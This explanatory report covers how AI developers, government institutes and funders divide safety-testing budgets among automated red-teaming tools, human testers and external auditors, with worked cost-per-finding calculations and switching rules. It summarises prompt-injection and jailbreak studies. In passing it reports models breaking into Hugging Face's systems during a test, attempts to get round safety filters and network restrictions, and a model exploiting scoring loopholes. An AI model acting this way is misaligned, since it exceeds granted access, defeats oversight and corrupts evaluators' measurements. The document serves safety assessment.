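# Dividing AI safety-assessment budgets between automated tools, human testers and external auditors

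## The three methods and the budget they share

AI safety assessment means finding out whether an AI system could cause serious harm and judging whether the evidence is good enough to let people use it. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, assess their new models before release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and outside evaluators, both nonprofit and commercial, test some of the same models. All of these organisations have limited money and few specialists, and most work against a release date. They can spend their resources on software that tests the model, people who test it, or an independent organisation that checks the developer's work. Each organisation divides its resources among these options, if only by default, and hardly any have publicly explained their choices.

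*Automated testing* uses software, usually driven by AI models, to generate test cases, run them against a system and score the results. In *human testing*, also called human red teaming, people employed or contracted by the payer probe a system for failures. An *external audit* is an assessment by an organisation independent of the developer, usually with access to non-public information.

These categories overlap. Automated and human testing differ in who or what probes the model, while an audit differs from both in who is responsible for the conclusion. An auditor will normally run automated tests and use its own human testers as well. A biologist whom the developer hires for a fortnight to attack its chatbot is a human tester, not an auditor, because she reports to the developer, even if she thinks independently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a stricter standard for audits, requiring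 outsiders to verify the developer's safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. A few days of queries to an unreleased model, with nothing else disclosed, would not meet that standard. The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification meant to withstand deception.

### One assessment, from threat model to release

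Suppose a developer is training a new chatbot and worries that it might give dangerous biological advice. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed enough about their procedures for readers to follow an assessment of this risk from start to finish, though the order and names of the stages vary between companies.

The work begins with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm through the system, how, and with what result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, contains two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. Under CB-1, the model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. Under CB-2, it substitutes for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. The choice of threat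 model affects the budget from the start, because checking for CB-1 means learning what near-novices can do with the chatbot's help, while checking for CB-2 requires people who can tell whether an original design would work, and such people are rare by the definition of the threat.

Automated testing starts while the model is still in training. Anthropic tests several snapshots, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and bases its final determination on both the version it plans to release and the trend leading up to it. Software is well suited to putting the same questions to every snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, well before release, OpenAI required Astra models to go through "blocking" alignment evaluations and then a period of restricted use before its own staff could use them widely as coding agents. OpenAI also used other AI models to attack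 Astra with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Half the prompts in its fixed test sets came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, so that a good score could not simply reflect training against the same attacker.

Human testers look for failures that nobody has yet written a test for. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company runs a campaign with outside experts. Staff use the threat model to set priorities and pick testers with the right knowledge. They then decide which version of the model to test, since an early version without safeguards exposes raw capability but cannot reveal gaps in the safeguards. Afterwards they sort the reports, decide whether each example breaks an existing policy or exposes a missing one, and turn the useful examples into automated tests for later models. This sorting is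 part of *triage*, the work of checking, grouping and ranking reported failures. Triage produces *confirmed findings*, which are distinct failures that someone has reproduced and judged real.

A developer may also run an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it. Anthropic reserves the right to skip these trials for models that do not advance the frontier of capability, reasoning that the result would probably not change the risk assessment. This is a sensible budgeting rule as long as the developer is right about where the frontier is.

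Developers have traditionally brought in external evaluators last. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house, while AISI tested the model's cyber skills and alignment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that an outside check on only the final version comes too late, because a model can do serious damage inside the company long before it is released. Apollo's main evidence is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Developers have begun to respond with *embedded evaluators*, external assessors who work inside a developer for a period with some of the access its staff have. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report of October 2026, six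 people from the nonprofit METR now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic.

The last step is *sign-off*, the decision by named people that the evidence is good enough to train further, deploy or release. The evidence need not be conclusive. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. More testing might have settled the question, but the companies spent money on safeguards instead, which is sometimes the better use of it.

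### Why the four resources do not convert freely

An assessment uses money, expert hours, computing power and calendar time before release. If money could buy the other three at a steady price, a payer could add everything up in dollars and compare methods on cost alone. This works for some purchases. A developer can buy more computing power, for example, and finish sooner by running software tests in parallel.

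The amount of computing power used in a test also affects the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test of hacking skill in which raising the model's allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. A payer who saves on computing power in such a test gets only a lower bound on the model's ability and may mistake it for the model's full ability.

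Expert hours are harder to buy. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. People then reviewed the runs, found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting loopholes in the scoring, and lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. More runs would not have corrected the error, because they would have used the same faulty scoring. Better automated review might have caught some of it, but people would still have needed to check that review. There are also fewer suitable people than clever ones. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators understand how tests of frontier models go wrong and hold no equity in the company, which excludes many of the people who know the systems best.

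Outsiders most often lack calendar time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled from the public record with an AI model's help and spot checks, lists mostly shorter periods: three weeks for METR's work on GPT-5, seven days for its access to GPT-4.5, and three working days for AISI on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research also received Opus 4.6 before release but declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. A larger fee probably would not have helped Apollo in those few days.

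There are two ways around the deadline, and each has a drawback. In an early post, *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the government institute considered doing most of its work on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and similar to the one awaiting release, but it acknowledged that nobody had yet defined "similar" precisely. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead assessed whole companies on a timetable independent of any release, and so gave up the chance to report on a particular model just before its public release.

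All four resources depend on the AI company's permission to test its model. Outside testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. Such a tester may have the money for a much larger test but be unable to run it. Companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on their good side, Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios.

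### Findings, frequencies and assurance

Testing yields at least three products: new findings, an estimate of how often a known failure occurs, and assurance that outsiders can trust. Payers speak of these as a single good, but the example of the chatbot that may give biological advice shows how much they differ.

Human testers are better suited to finding routes to dangerous advice that nobody on the developer's staff has thought of, such as a series of harmless-looking laboratory questions whose answers add up to a protocol. Recognising the danger takes someone who knows which steps are hard in practice. OpenAI reported in 2024 that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that did not work. That observation is old for this field, and the same post described a training method intended to overcome the problem. The division of labour between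 people and tools has also blurred since. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, one attack pattern that works across many prompts, when they tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests. They used OpenAI's own coding agent to build the tool that applied it, so the case is better evidence for skilled people with software than for people alone.

Automated testing has the advantage when the developer already knows about a failure and wants to know how often ordinary users will run into it, because measuring a low rate takes many conversations. If the failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for small *p*. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer therefore needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. A person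 who spent five minutes on each would need 2,500 hours, well over a working year.

Running many conversations does not help, however, if they are the wrong ones. OpenAI warns that its evaluations built from difficult examples do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in typical use. Data from ordinary work comes closer to measuring frequency. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5 and reported attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, together with rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Both figures depend on how much the monitors miss.

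External audits are better suited to providing assurance than the other two methods. Even if a developer has an excellent estimate of how often its model gives dangerous biological advice, a health ministry has little reason to accept that estimate from a company with a product to sell. The ministry needs the word of someone who has seen the evidence and is free to report what is wrong with it, so an auditor's right to publish matters as much as its skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report at the lowest of three planned levels of access, and NDTV reports that evaluators at that level need approval to publish. METR, at the highest level, doesn't need approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly. A criticism that SecureBio could deliver only in private would still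 help Anthropic correct its report, but it would not help the ministry.

Cost per confirmed finding is therefore the wrong measure for an audit, though it is the natural one for a campaign of human testing. An auditor who examines the biological evidence for two months and finds no new failure may have delivered exactly what the payer ordered.

### Who pays, and what they are buying

Of those who pay for assessments, the developer can use findings most directly, because it can retrain the model or change its safeguards. It also needs to estimate how often problems occur when deciding whether to release the model. Its reasons for buying assurance vary. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets outsiders examine the material and report their conclusions.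 The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says external evaluators can help confirm that a company's internal tests measure what they should.

A government institute cannot fix the model, but it can pay for evidence that does not depend on the developer's account. Some of that evidence also helps the developer, since UK AISI aims to report its results to the company before deployment. An institute can also fund resources that other testers can use, as UK AISI did when it released its framework for running evaluations as open-source software.

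The remaining payer is a philanthropic foundation, or a pooled fund to which several companies or governments contribute. Such a funder is most useful for checks that nobody else is willing to pay for. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes developers, academics, auditors and journalists each paying to run overlapping tests on overlapping models, with almost none of the detailed results available for reuse. It warns that outside validation of the most expensive tests will be partial, and sometimes absent, unless somebody subsidises it. A pooled funder could pay for such a run once and publish the logs. Because it would be paying for independence and reuse, it might reasonably accept a higher price per finding than a developer would.

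These payers rarely publish itemised assessment budgets, so how much they spend on each method is mostly unknown. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including dangerous-capability tests, uplift trials and external testing before release, but none covers assessment spending. Most of the available evidence is therefore indirect, consisting of benchmark prices, team sizes and lengths of access. Even these can be hard to add up. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, which is 24 person-months if all six work full time. OpenAI supplies the tools and computing power, so neither organisation's accounts alone would contain the full cost.

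Disclosure of assessment budgets may improve, though unevenly. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the budget behind each result, and lists turns, tokens, attempts, elapsed time and the cost of running the model. The list omits the hours people spend designing the test and reading the output.

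## What a confirmed finding costs

A payer who wants to discover new failures can compare tools with people on price. The comparison is fair only if the price covers everything spent on the way to a finding and the count leaves out whatever did not survive checking:

*cost per confirmed finding = (setup + running + triage) ÷ distinct confirmed findings*

Setup costs come before the first test and cover writing or licensing a tool, building a test environment, or recruiting and briefing testers. Running costs cover computing power, model usage fees, and the hours of anyone who probes the system or looks after the software. Triage costs are mostly for people's time.

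### A worked example

In a hypothetical campaign, an automated tool costs $8,000 to set up and $2,000 to run, and it flags 500 conversations as failures. Someone then reads the flagged conversations at $20 each, which adds $10,000, and confirms 10 distinct failures. The campaign costs $20,000 in total, or $2,000 per confirmed finding, although the running cost is only $4 per flag. A group of experts charges $15,000 to attack the same model and check their own reports, and finds 6 failures, at $2,500 each.

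The tool still costs less per confirmed finding, but by a fifth rather than by a factor of several hundred. Half of its cost is triage, because people read 50 flags for every failure they keep. Halving the running cost would save $100 per finding, while software that halved the reading by grouping obvious duplicates would save $500. A payer with spare engineering time should probably use it to reduce the reading before trying to make the attacks cheaper.

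The payer covers most of the setup cost only once. If the tool works equally well on the next model, the second campaign costs $12,000, or $1,200 per finding, and the average over four campaigns, including setup, falls to $1,400 per finding. The experts charge roughly the same every time. This is the best cost argument for automation, and it depends on the tool continuing to find problems as models improve.

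Ten findings at $2,000 each may also be a poor purchase if they are all trivial. The usual remedy is to give each finding a weight for severity and divide the cost by the total weight. Suppose the payer gives a minor failure 1 point, a serious one 3 and a critical one 10, and the two campaigns turn out like this:

| | Tool | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Minor failures | 8 | 2 |
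| Serious failures | 2 | 3 |
| Critical failures | 0 | 1 |
| Total points | 14 | 21 |
| Cost per finding | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Cost per point | $1,429 | $714 |

With these weights, the experts cost half as much. The weights are made up, but the conclusion depends little on them here. Even if a critical failure counted for no more than a serious one, the experts would still be cheaper as long as either counted for more than 1.6 minor failures. When the conclusion does depend on the weights, the payer should know that before signing anything. It also helps to fix the weights before the results arrive, since anyone who already knows who found what can pick weights that favor the answer they want.

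### Published prices for automated findings

Published prices are far below $2,000. Some of the lowest are in *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that looks for prompt injection. In a prompt injection, text that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a calendar entry, causes the agent to do something its user didn't ask for. The researchers, most of them at Google, ran the tool on simulated agents that handled banking, travel, shopping and similar work, using four models as attackers. The average cost per confirmed vulnerability ranged from $0.23 to $2.00, depending on the attacker and how complicated the work was.

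These figures cover only tokens. They leave out the engineering cost of building the tool and the simulated workplaces, which He and colleagues took from two existing benchmarks. They also include almost no human triage, because software can check in a simulation whether the money moved or the email went out. Fixed rules decide whether an attack counts, and a language model helps interpret the difficult cases. It is hard to imagine a similar rule for deciding whether a chatbot's answer about laboratory technique would help a poisoner.

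The paper also doesn't make clear whether the price is per distinct vulnerability or per successful test, and the difference could be large. Each run of the tool allows up to 128 tests. If the researchers made one run in each of their seven simulated domains, the success rates they report for their strongest attacker imply as many as 413 successful tests, while they count 96 distinct vulnerabilities. If the published price is per successful test, a distinct vulnerability would then cost about four times as much. The tool would still be cheap, at under $10 per distinct vulnerability.

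A price per finding applies only to one tool and one target at one time, so last year's figure is a bad guide to next year's budget. He et al. left three competing methods out of their cost table because at most 0.7% of those methods' attempts succeeded against an agent running Gemini 3.7 Flash. One of the three had a 68% success rate on the same benchmark, by a slightly different measure, when the older Gemini 2.5 Flash was both attacker and target. If an attempt costs the same in both cases, the running cost of a success has risen nearly a hundredfold.

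The other detailed cost figures come from ordinary network security, so they are only an analogue. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, the independent researcher dos Santos (2026) had AI models try to break into the Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a practice network of five machines with deliberately planted weaknesses. In most runs the models worked inside a harness, software that gives a model specialised instructions, tracks what it has learned and requires proof for its claims. With the harness, three Claude models produced confirmed findings at $2.68 to $3.63 each. Without it, the newest of the three, Claude Opus 4.8, cost $8.26 per finding, because it cost more in total ($148.60 against $112.40 with the harness) and found fewer weaknesses (18 against 31).

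The oldest model had the lowest average cost per finding, $2.68, and also found the fewest weaknesses, 27. Moving up to Opus 4.8 would have cost another $40 and brought four more findings, at about $10 each. Anyone protecting a real network would pay that, but a payer who chose the lowest average would forgo those findings. The decision should therefore depend on the cost of the additional findings.

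These prices again cover only model usage. They exclude the work of building the harness and the practice network, and the time experts spent checking the findings for false alarms. The rate dos Santos gives for a junior human tester, $150 an hour, allows a rough estimate of the checking cost. If a reviewer at that rate spends 20 minutes on each report, each report costs another $50. The harness with Opus 4.8 produced 32 reports, one of them false, so its price per confirmed finding rises from $3.63 to about $55. The same model without the harness produced 25 reports, seven of them false, so its price rises from $8.26 to about $78. Review accounts for about nine-tenths of the cost in each case. Twenty minutes may be too long, since most of the harness's reports came with the full output that proved the finding. At five minutes per report, the harness would still cost about $17 per finding,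 more than four times the published price.

The cost per finding depends on how findings are counted. The 31 findings include repeats of the same misconfiguration on different machines. dos Santos lists 22 unique ones, in 14 categories of technique. The same $112.40 therefore works out to $3.63 per finding, $5.11 per unique finding or $8.03 per category. All three counts are valid. A network administrator who must repair every machine cares about all 31, while a developer who can remove a whole class of failure by retraining cares more about the categories. A contract that pays per finding needs to define what counts as one.

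Severity is easier to score in network security than in AI safety, because network security has a common scale, CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. The harness's scores differed from the experts' by 0.12 points on average. The unassisted models' scores differed by 0.74 points, and they placed four findings two severity bands away from the experts' ratings. So even on an established scale, a payer who lets an unassisted model weight its own findings by severity may get weights that are badly wrong.

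The study has weaknesses. It has a single author, and it gives the number of unassisted runs as nine in one place and 27 in another. The network was also built to be broken into, which dos Santos says makes autonomous tools look better than they would on real networks. A real network, like a real AI model, may have few failures left to find, so the same running cost would be spread over fewer findings.

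### Paying for the runs that fail

A tool's failed runs can cost much more than its successful ones, and the budget has to cover both. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 70 puzzles in attacking AI systems. Each puzzle hid a string of characters, called a flag, that a model could obtain only by solving the puzzle. Successful runs typically cost between $0.002 and $6.06. Failed runs cost between $0.096 and $133.35, and on average they used nearly six times as many tokens.

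The experiment's settings caused part of the gap, because they did not let a model give up before 100 steps. Dawson and colleagues suggest that models might benefit from abandoning unpromising attempts sooner. A payer can get a similar effect by capping each run at slightly more steps than successful runs usually need. The cap will occasionally cut off a run that would have succeeded late, and that run may have been the one that would have found a rare but catastrophic failure.

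The average costs per run allow a fuller calculation for two of the models. Each attempted all 70 puzzles ten times, for a total of 700 runs.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per run | $6.70 | $0.13 |
| Cost of 700 runs | $4,690 | $91 |
| Successful runs | 328 | 118 |
| Distinct puzzles solved | 43 | 27 |
| Cost per successful run | $14.30 | $0.77 |
| Cost per distinct puzzle solved | $109 | $3.37 |

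Successful runs alone suggest that a solution costs at most $6.06, but Claude's cost $109 each once failures are included and repeats removed. Both models are old and their prices no longer apply, but the same calculation applies to newer ones. The comparison between the models resembles the one between the two Claude versions in the GOAD study, but the sums are larger. Claude cost about $4,600 more in total and solved 16 more puzzles, which is $287 for each additional one. Whether that is expensive depends on what the additional findings are. It probably is for a way to make a chatbot swear, but it is very little for a route to a working pathogen.

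Using flags also leaves out a cost that would arise in ordinary use. Over all their runs, including failed ones, the twelve models submitted 73,182 wrong flags and solved a puzzle 1,652 times, or about 44 wrong flags for each solve. A computer rejected the wrong flags for free. If each had been a report of dangerous behaviour that a person had to read at $20 a case, triage would have cost almost $1.5 million. Automatic checking makes these tests very good value, but a payer should be wary of applying their prices to tests without it.

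### What people cost

Prices for human findings are much harder to come by. Dos Santos gives $150 an hour as an illustrative rate for ordinary security work, but no human took part in the experiment. Assuming a junior tester would need 8 to 16 hours to match the tool's coverage, the bill would be $1,200 to $2,400, or $39 to $77 for each of 31 findings. The study compares that bill with the $112.40 spent on model usage, which makes the person 10 to 21 times as expensive. With a 20-minute review of each report, however, the tool costs $55 per finding, about the same as the person. The person's reports would also need review, though less of it if the tester confirms each finding before writing it up. Dos Santos also notes that human testers bring judgement and advice on repairs, which a price per finding leaves out.

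Contests are another way to pay human testers. Gray Swan, which ran a contest in attacking AI agents with UK AISI, lists sums of about $2,600 to $9,300 beside the names of the testers in third to tenth place, presumably prize money. An organiser can get a great many attempts without paying for most of the hours, because testers who find nothing aren't paid. Prizes therefore understate the effort behind each finding and are a poor basis for estimating what the same work would cost at an hourly rate. A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for each accepted report, works similarly. The payer knows the price of an accepted report in advance, but not how many bad or duplicate reports staff will have to read.

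The distinction matters because testers vary widely. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 41.1% of the people who attempted the language-model challenges on Crucible, the website from which the AIRTBench puzzles come, never solved one. A contest organiser would have paid those people nothing, while an employer would have paid for their time. Half of the users made 18 attempts or fewer, while the most persistent made 37,698. A payer therefore can't judge from an average price per human finding whether the people it can hire are any good. The experts a developer most needs for biological threats are even scarcer than good hackers, and their fees are not public.

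Automated testing uses people's time too. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a paper by the security firm Dreadnode in which one operator, helped by an AI agent, ran 674 attacks on a Meta model in roughly three hours. At $150 an hour, the operator's time would cost $450, or 67 cents per attack. That is nearly three times the lowest ASPIRE price for a whole vulnerability, and it covers only an attempt, not a confirmed finding. According to the article, agents now do configuration work that operators used to do by hand. If so, the labour per attack has fallen a good deal, and triage is likely to take a growing share of what remains.

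### Head-to-head comparisons

The largest comparison of people and automation on the same tasks is the Crucible study. Mulla and colleagues at Dreadnode, the firm that runs the Crucible site, analysed 214,271 attempts made by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they took on, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

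These percentages treat one user's work on one challenge as a single unit, however many attempts it took. Across the whole site, 1.97% of attempts succeeded. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged 8. The higher success rate therefore came with far more attempts, which is fine where each attempt takes almost no time or money, but less so where each one takes an hour of computing or somebody has to read the output.

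How much of the difference automation caused is also unclear, because users chose their own method. People who can write a script to attack a language model may well be better at attacking one by hand too, and they may be more persistent. On the other hand, Mulla and colleagues point out that people had no reason to automate a challenge they could solve in five minutes, so they mostly automated the harder ones. The true advantage could be larger or smaller than 22 points, depending on which effect is stronger.

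The labels are uncertain as well. The researchers used behavioural rules, a trained classifier and two language models to decide which sessions were automated, and they think they probably labelled some manual work as automated. More than half of the cases in the "automated" group also included manual work by the user. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones. Users who solved a challenge with their first script had no need to try anything else, so the gap doesn't show that human involvement made things worse.

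People working by hand had the higher success rate on five of the 30 challenges, though some of those comparisons involve only a handful of automated users. People were also faster when they succeeded, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automation. The paper reports this as a 5.2-fold advantage, but its own medians give nearly eight. The paper is inconsistent about which kinds of challenge people solved faster. According to the abstract, they were faster at creative reasoning. In the detailed analysis, they were about 13 minutes faster on challenges that called for systematic exploration, supposedly the strength of automation, while automation was about 12 minutes faster where the target was connected to other systems. The study should therefore not be used to decide which kinds of task go to people.

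The speed figures do support a more modest rule, that people should try a new model for an afternoon before anyone builds software to test it. A minute and a half of a tester's time costs $3.75 at $150 an hour, and a tool that takes a day to write can't match that for a failure that needs finding only once. The tool becomes worth its setup cost once testers have found the easy failures, or when the payer wants to repeat the test on every later version.

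A more recent comparison favours automation much more strongly. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. OpenAI rebuilt a published prompt-injection contest and compared GPT‑Red's attacks on GPT‑5.1 with those that human testers had devised separately. GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. The scenarios differed from those used to train GPT‑Red, so it had not memorised the answers.

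According to OpenAI, an early version of GPT‑Red found a new class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT‑5.1. After practising on a simulation, GPT‑Red also met all three of its goals against a real AI-run vending machine in the company's office. These impressive results suggest that automated attackers have moved past the repetitiveness OpenAI observed in 2024.

A funder can draw only limited conclusions from this result. The developer ran the comparison on its own product, and its account omits the hours people spent and the tokens GPT‑Red used. The contest also specified the scenarios and goals in advance, so testers did not have to recognize dangers that nobody had anticipated, which is a large part of what developers hire experts to do.

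Neither experiment yields a cost per finding, and spending records alone would not supply one, because a person's attempt and a program's attempt are not comparable. A person may think for ten minutes, send one message and learn something from the reply, while a program sends hundreds of variations in the same time. Counting attempts therefore favors the person, and counting solved challenges favors whichever side kept going longest. Time is also a poor common measure. The Crucible study counts all the time from a user's first submission to the successful one, including nights and weekends. AIRTBench reports that models were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges, and it lists an average human time of 41.6 hours for one fairly easy puzzle that 82% of people solved. If AIRTBench measured time the same way, most of those hours were not spent on the puzzle, and an employer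 would not have paid for them.

A payer could run a better comparison by giving a team of human testers and a team with an automated tool the same budget, the same model and the same two weeks. The payer would then mix the teams' reports together, remove the names, and have one group of reviewers decide which findings are real, distinct and serious. The reviewers' time on each report would be charged to the team that produced it. None of the studies above did this, although a developer that already pays for both methods could do it for little more than the cost of the reviewers.

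### When automated testing is expensive

GPT‑Red also shows how large a setup cost can be. OpenAI says it trained the model with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, the stage at which a developer turns a raw model into a usable product. It gives no figure in dollars. The formula nevertheless shows how many findings such an investment needs to pay for itself:

*break-even number of findings = extra setup cost ÷ saving per finding*

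Suppose training the tool cost $10 million more than setting up a human testing programme, and each finding cost $1,000 to produce and check with the tool, against $2,500 with human testers. The tool would save $1,500 per finding and break even after about 6,700 distinct confirmed findings. A company with a stream of new models and products might reach that number, but a government institute that tests a few models a year probably would not.

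OpenAI's assessment cost is lower than this calculation implies, because finding failures was not GPT‑Red's main purpose. GPT‑Red produced attacks for training GPT‑5.6, and OpenAI reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol fails on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections one-sixth as often as its best production model of four months earlier. Much of the cost of training GPT‑Red therefore paid for a more robust product and should not be counted as assessment. An outside evaluator with no model to train could use the tool only for assessment.

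Success of this kind also makes the next finding more expensive. GPT‑5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections, so the tool needs an average of 2,000 attempts for each successful injection. If an attempt costs ten cents, each successful injection costs $200, not including the cost of checking whether it is new. At a 95% success rate, it would have cost about 11 cents. Yields also fall within a single campaign as testers use up the easy failures, so they have to decide when to switch methods.

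Long tests can be expensive to run even without any special training. Many early safety tests consisted of a question and an answer, and each cost a fraction of a cent. Testing what an AI agent can do over hours of work costs much more, because the agent reads and writes millions of tokens and may use most of its allowance before it succeeds or fails. In AISI's test of hacking skill, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens.

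The nine models in the GOAD study cost between roughly $3.50 and $10.80 per million tokens. At those prices, one attempt with an allowance of 100 million tokens costs $350 to $1,080. Fifty tasks with ten attempts each, a small sample for distinguishing skill from luck, cost between $174,000 and $540,000. Running the test on four snapshots of a model during training brings the total to between $0.7 million and $2.2 million. Discounts for text that a model reads repeatedly could lower this, and a developer running its own model pays the running costs instead of the list price. An allowance of 10 million tokens would cut these totals to a tenth, but the test might then underestimate the model.

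At these sums, automated testing may not be cheaper than human testing. A single suite at the upper end costs as much as 3,600 hours of human testing at $150 an hour, or about two people for a year. The testers could not replace the suite, because it measures the most a model can do and they would look for ways it fails, but both are paid for from one budget. Falling token prices will not necessarily make suites cheaper, since evaluators must give agents longer tasks and larger token allowances to keep up with what the agents can do.

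Long tests also make it more important to check the tasks before running them. A badly written test that costs a fraction of a cent wastes almost nothing, so it makes sense to run it and see. But when each attempt costs $1,000, a scoring error that invalidates the whole suite wastes half a million dollars. Having an expert spend a day checking the tasks beforehand costs $1,200 at the same hourly rate, which would be worthwhile even with only a one-in-four-hundred chance of preventing such an error.

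## Diminishing returns and when to switch methods

Each new finding costs more as a campaign goes on, because testers meet the common failures first and then keep meeting them. Suppose a chatbot has one failure that occurs in 1 of every 20 test conversations and another that occurs in 1 of every 2,000. After 100 tests, the testers will have seen the common failure about five times and will have had a 5% chance of seeing the rare one. After another 900 tests, they will have seen the common failure about 45 more times, and more likely than not they will still have missed the rare one.

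Human testers repeat themselves less exactly than automated tools do, but a tester has a limited number of ideas and normally tries the most promising ones first. Similarly, an auditor will probably notice the biggest gap in a developer's evidence in the first week.

The best data on falling yields come from fuzzing, a kind of software testing in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see what crashes it. In data plotted by the blog Shape of Code (2023), eight fuzzers ran more than 15,000 times in total on the program JasPer and found 77 distinct coding mistakes. The researchers didn't fix the mistakes between runs, so the fuzzers kept finding the same ones.

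It is hard to tell during a testing campaign whether it will find anything more. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which generated some 10 trillion test inputs a day for more than 50 open-source projects and gave each project roughly the same time. Some campaigns stopped making progress after a few hours, while others were still progressing days later.

### Failure types as species

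Böhme, a computer scientist, borrowed a remedy from ecology. Ecologists who want to know how many insect species live in a forest cannot catch them all. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme 2018) cites a survey that took 102 researchers and 66 person-years to collect 129,494 insects and other arthropods, from 6,144 species, in less than half a hectare of rainforest. Ecologists therefore estimate how many species they have missed from those they have caught, and the rare species are the most informative. Many more species probably remain to be found if half of those caught appear only once, but few if nearly all appear dozens of times.

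In Böhme's version, each test is a captured animal and each type of failure is a species. The payer needs four counts: the number of tests *n*, the number of failure types found so far *S*, the number of types seen exactly once *f*₁, and the number seen exactly twice *f*₂. They go into two formulas:

*discovery probability = f₁ ÷ n*

*estimated total number of types = S + f₁² ÷ (2·f₂)*

The discovery probability is the chance that the next test reveals a type of failure not seen before. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed an estimate of it while working at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014). The estimate is *f*₁ ÷ *n*, where *f*₁ is the number of failure types seen exactly once and *n* is the number of tests. Each type seen once comes from a single test that would have revealed a new type even if it had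 been run last, so the share of such tests estimates the chance that the next test will reveal one.

Ecologists call the second formula Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao, who published it in 1984. It compares the number of types seen once with the number seen twice. If many types have appeared once and few have appeared twice, the campaign has only begun to sample its rare failures, so the formula adds a large number of unseen types. If no type has appeared exactly twice, *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) ÷ 2 replaces the added term. Böhme notes that estimates of this kind are lower bounds on the true total.

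### A switching rule

Suppose an automated tool has run 1,000 tests on a chatbot and found 24 types of failure, 12 of them once and 6 twice. The discovery probability is 12 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2%. The estimated total is 24 + 144 ÷ 12 = 36 types, so the tool has probably found no more than two-thirds of the chatbot's failure types.

If each test costs $5, the next new type will cost about $5 ÷ 0.012, or $417. Suppose also that human experts find new types at $2,500 each, a price that includes their checking. The tool is still much cheaper, and it stays cheaper until the two prices meet:

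*switch when discovery probability < cost per test ÷ experts' cost per new type*

Here the threshold is $5 ÷ $2,500, or 0.2%. Böhme also gives formulas for projecting a campaign forward, which show roughly when the tool will reach that threshold.

| Tests run | Types found | Discovery probability | Cost of the next new type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 1.2% | $417 |
| 2,000 | 32 | 0.44% | $1,130 |
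| 2,800 | 34 | 0.2% | $2,520 |
| 4,000 | 35 | 0.06% | $8,360 |

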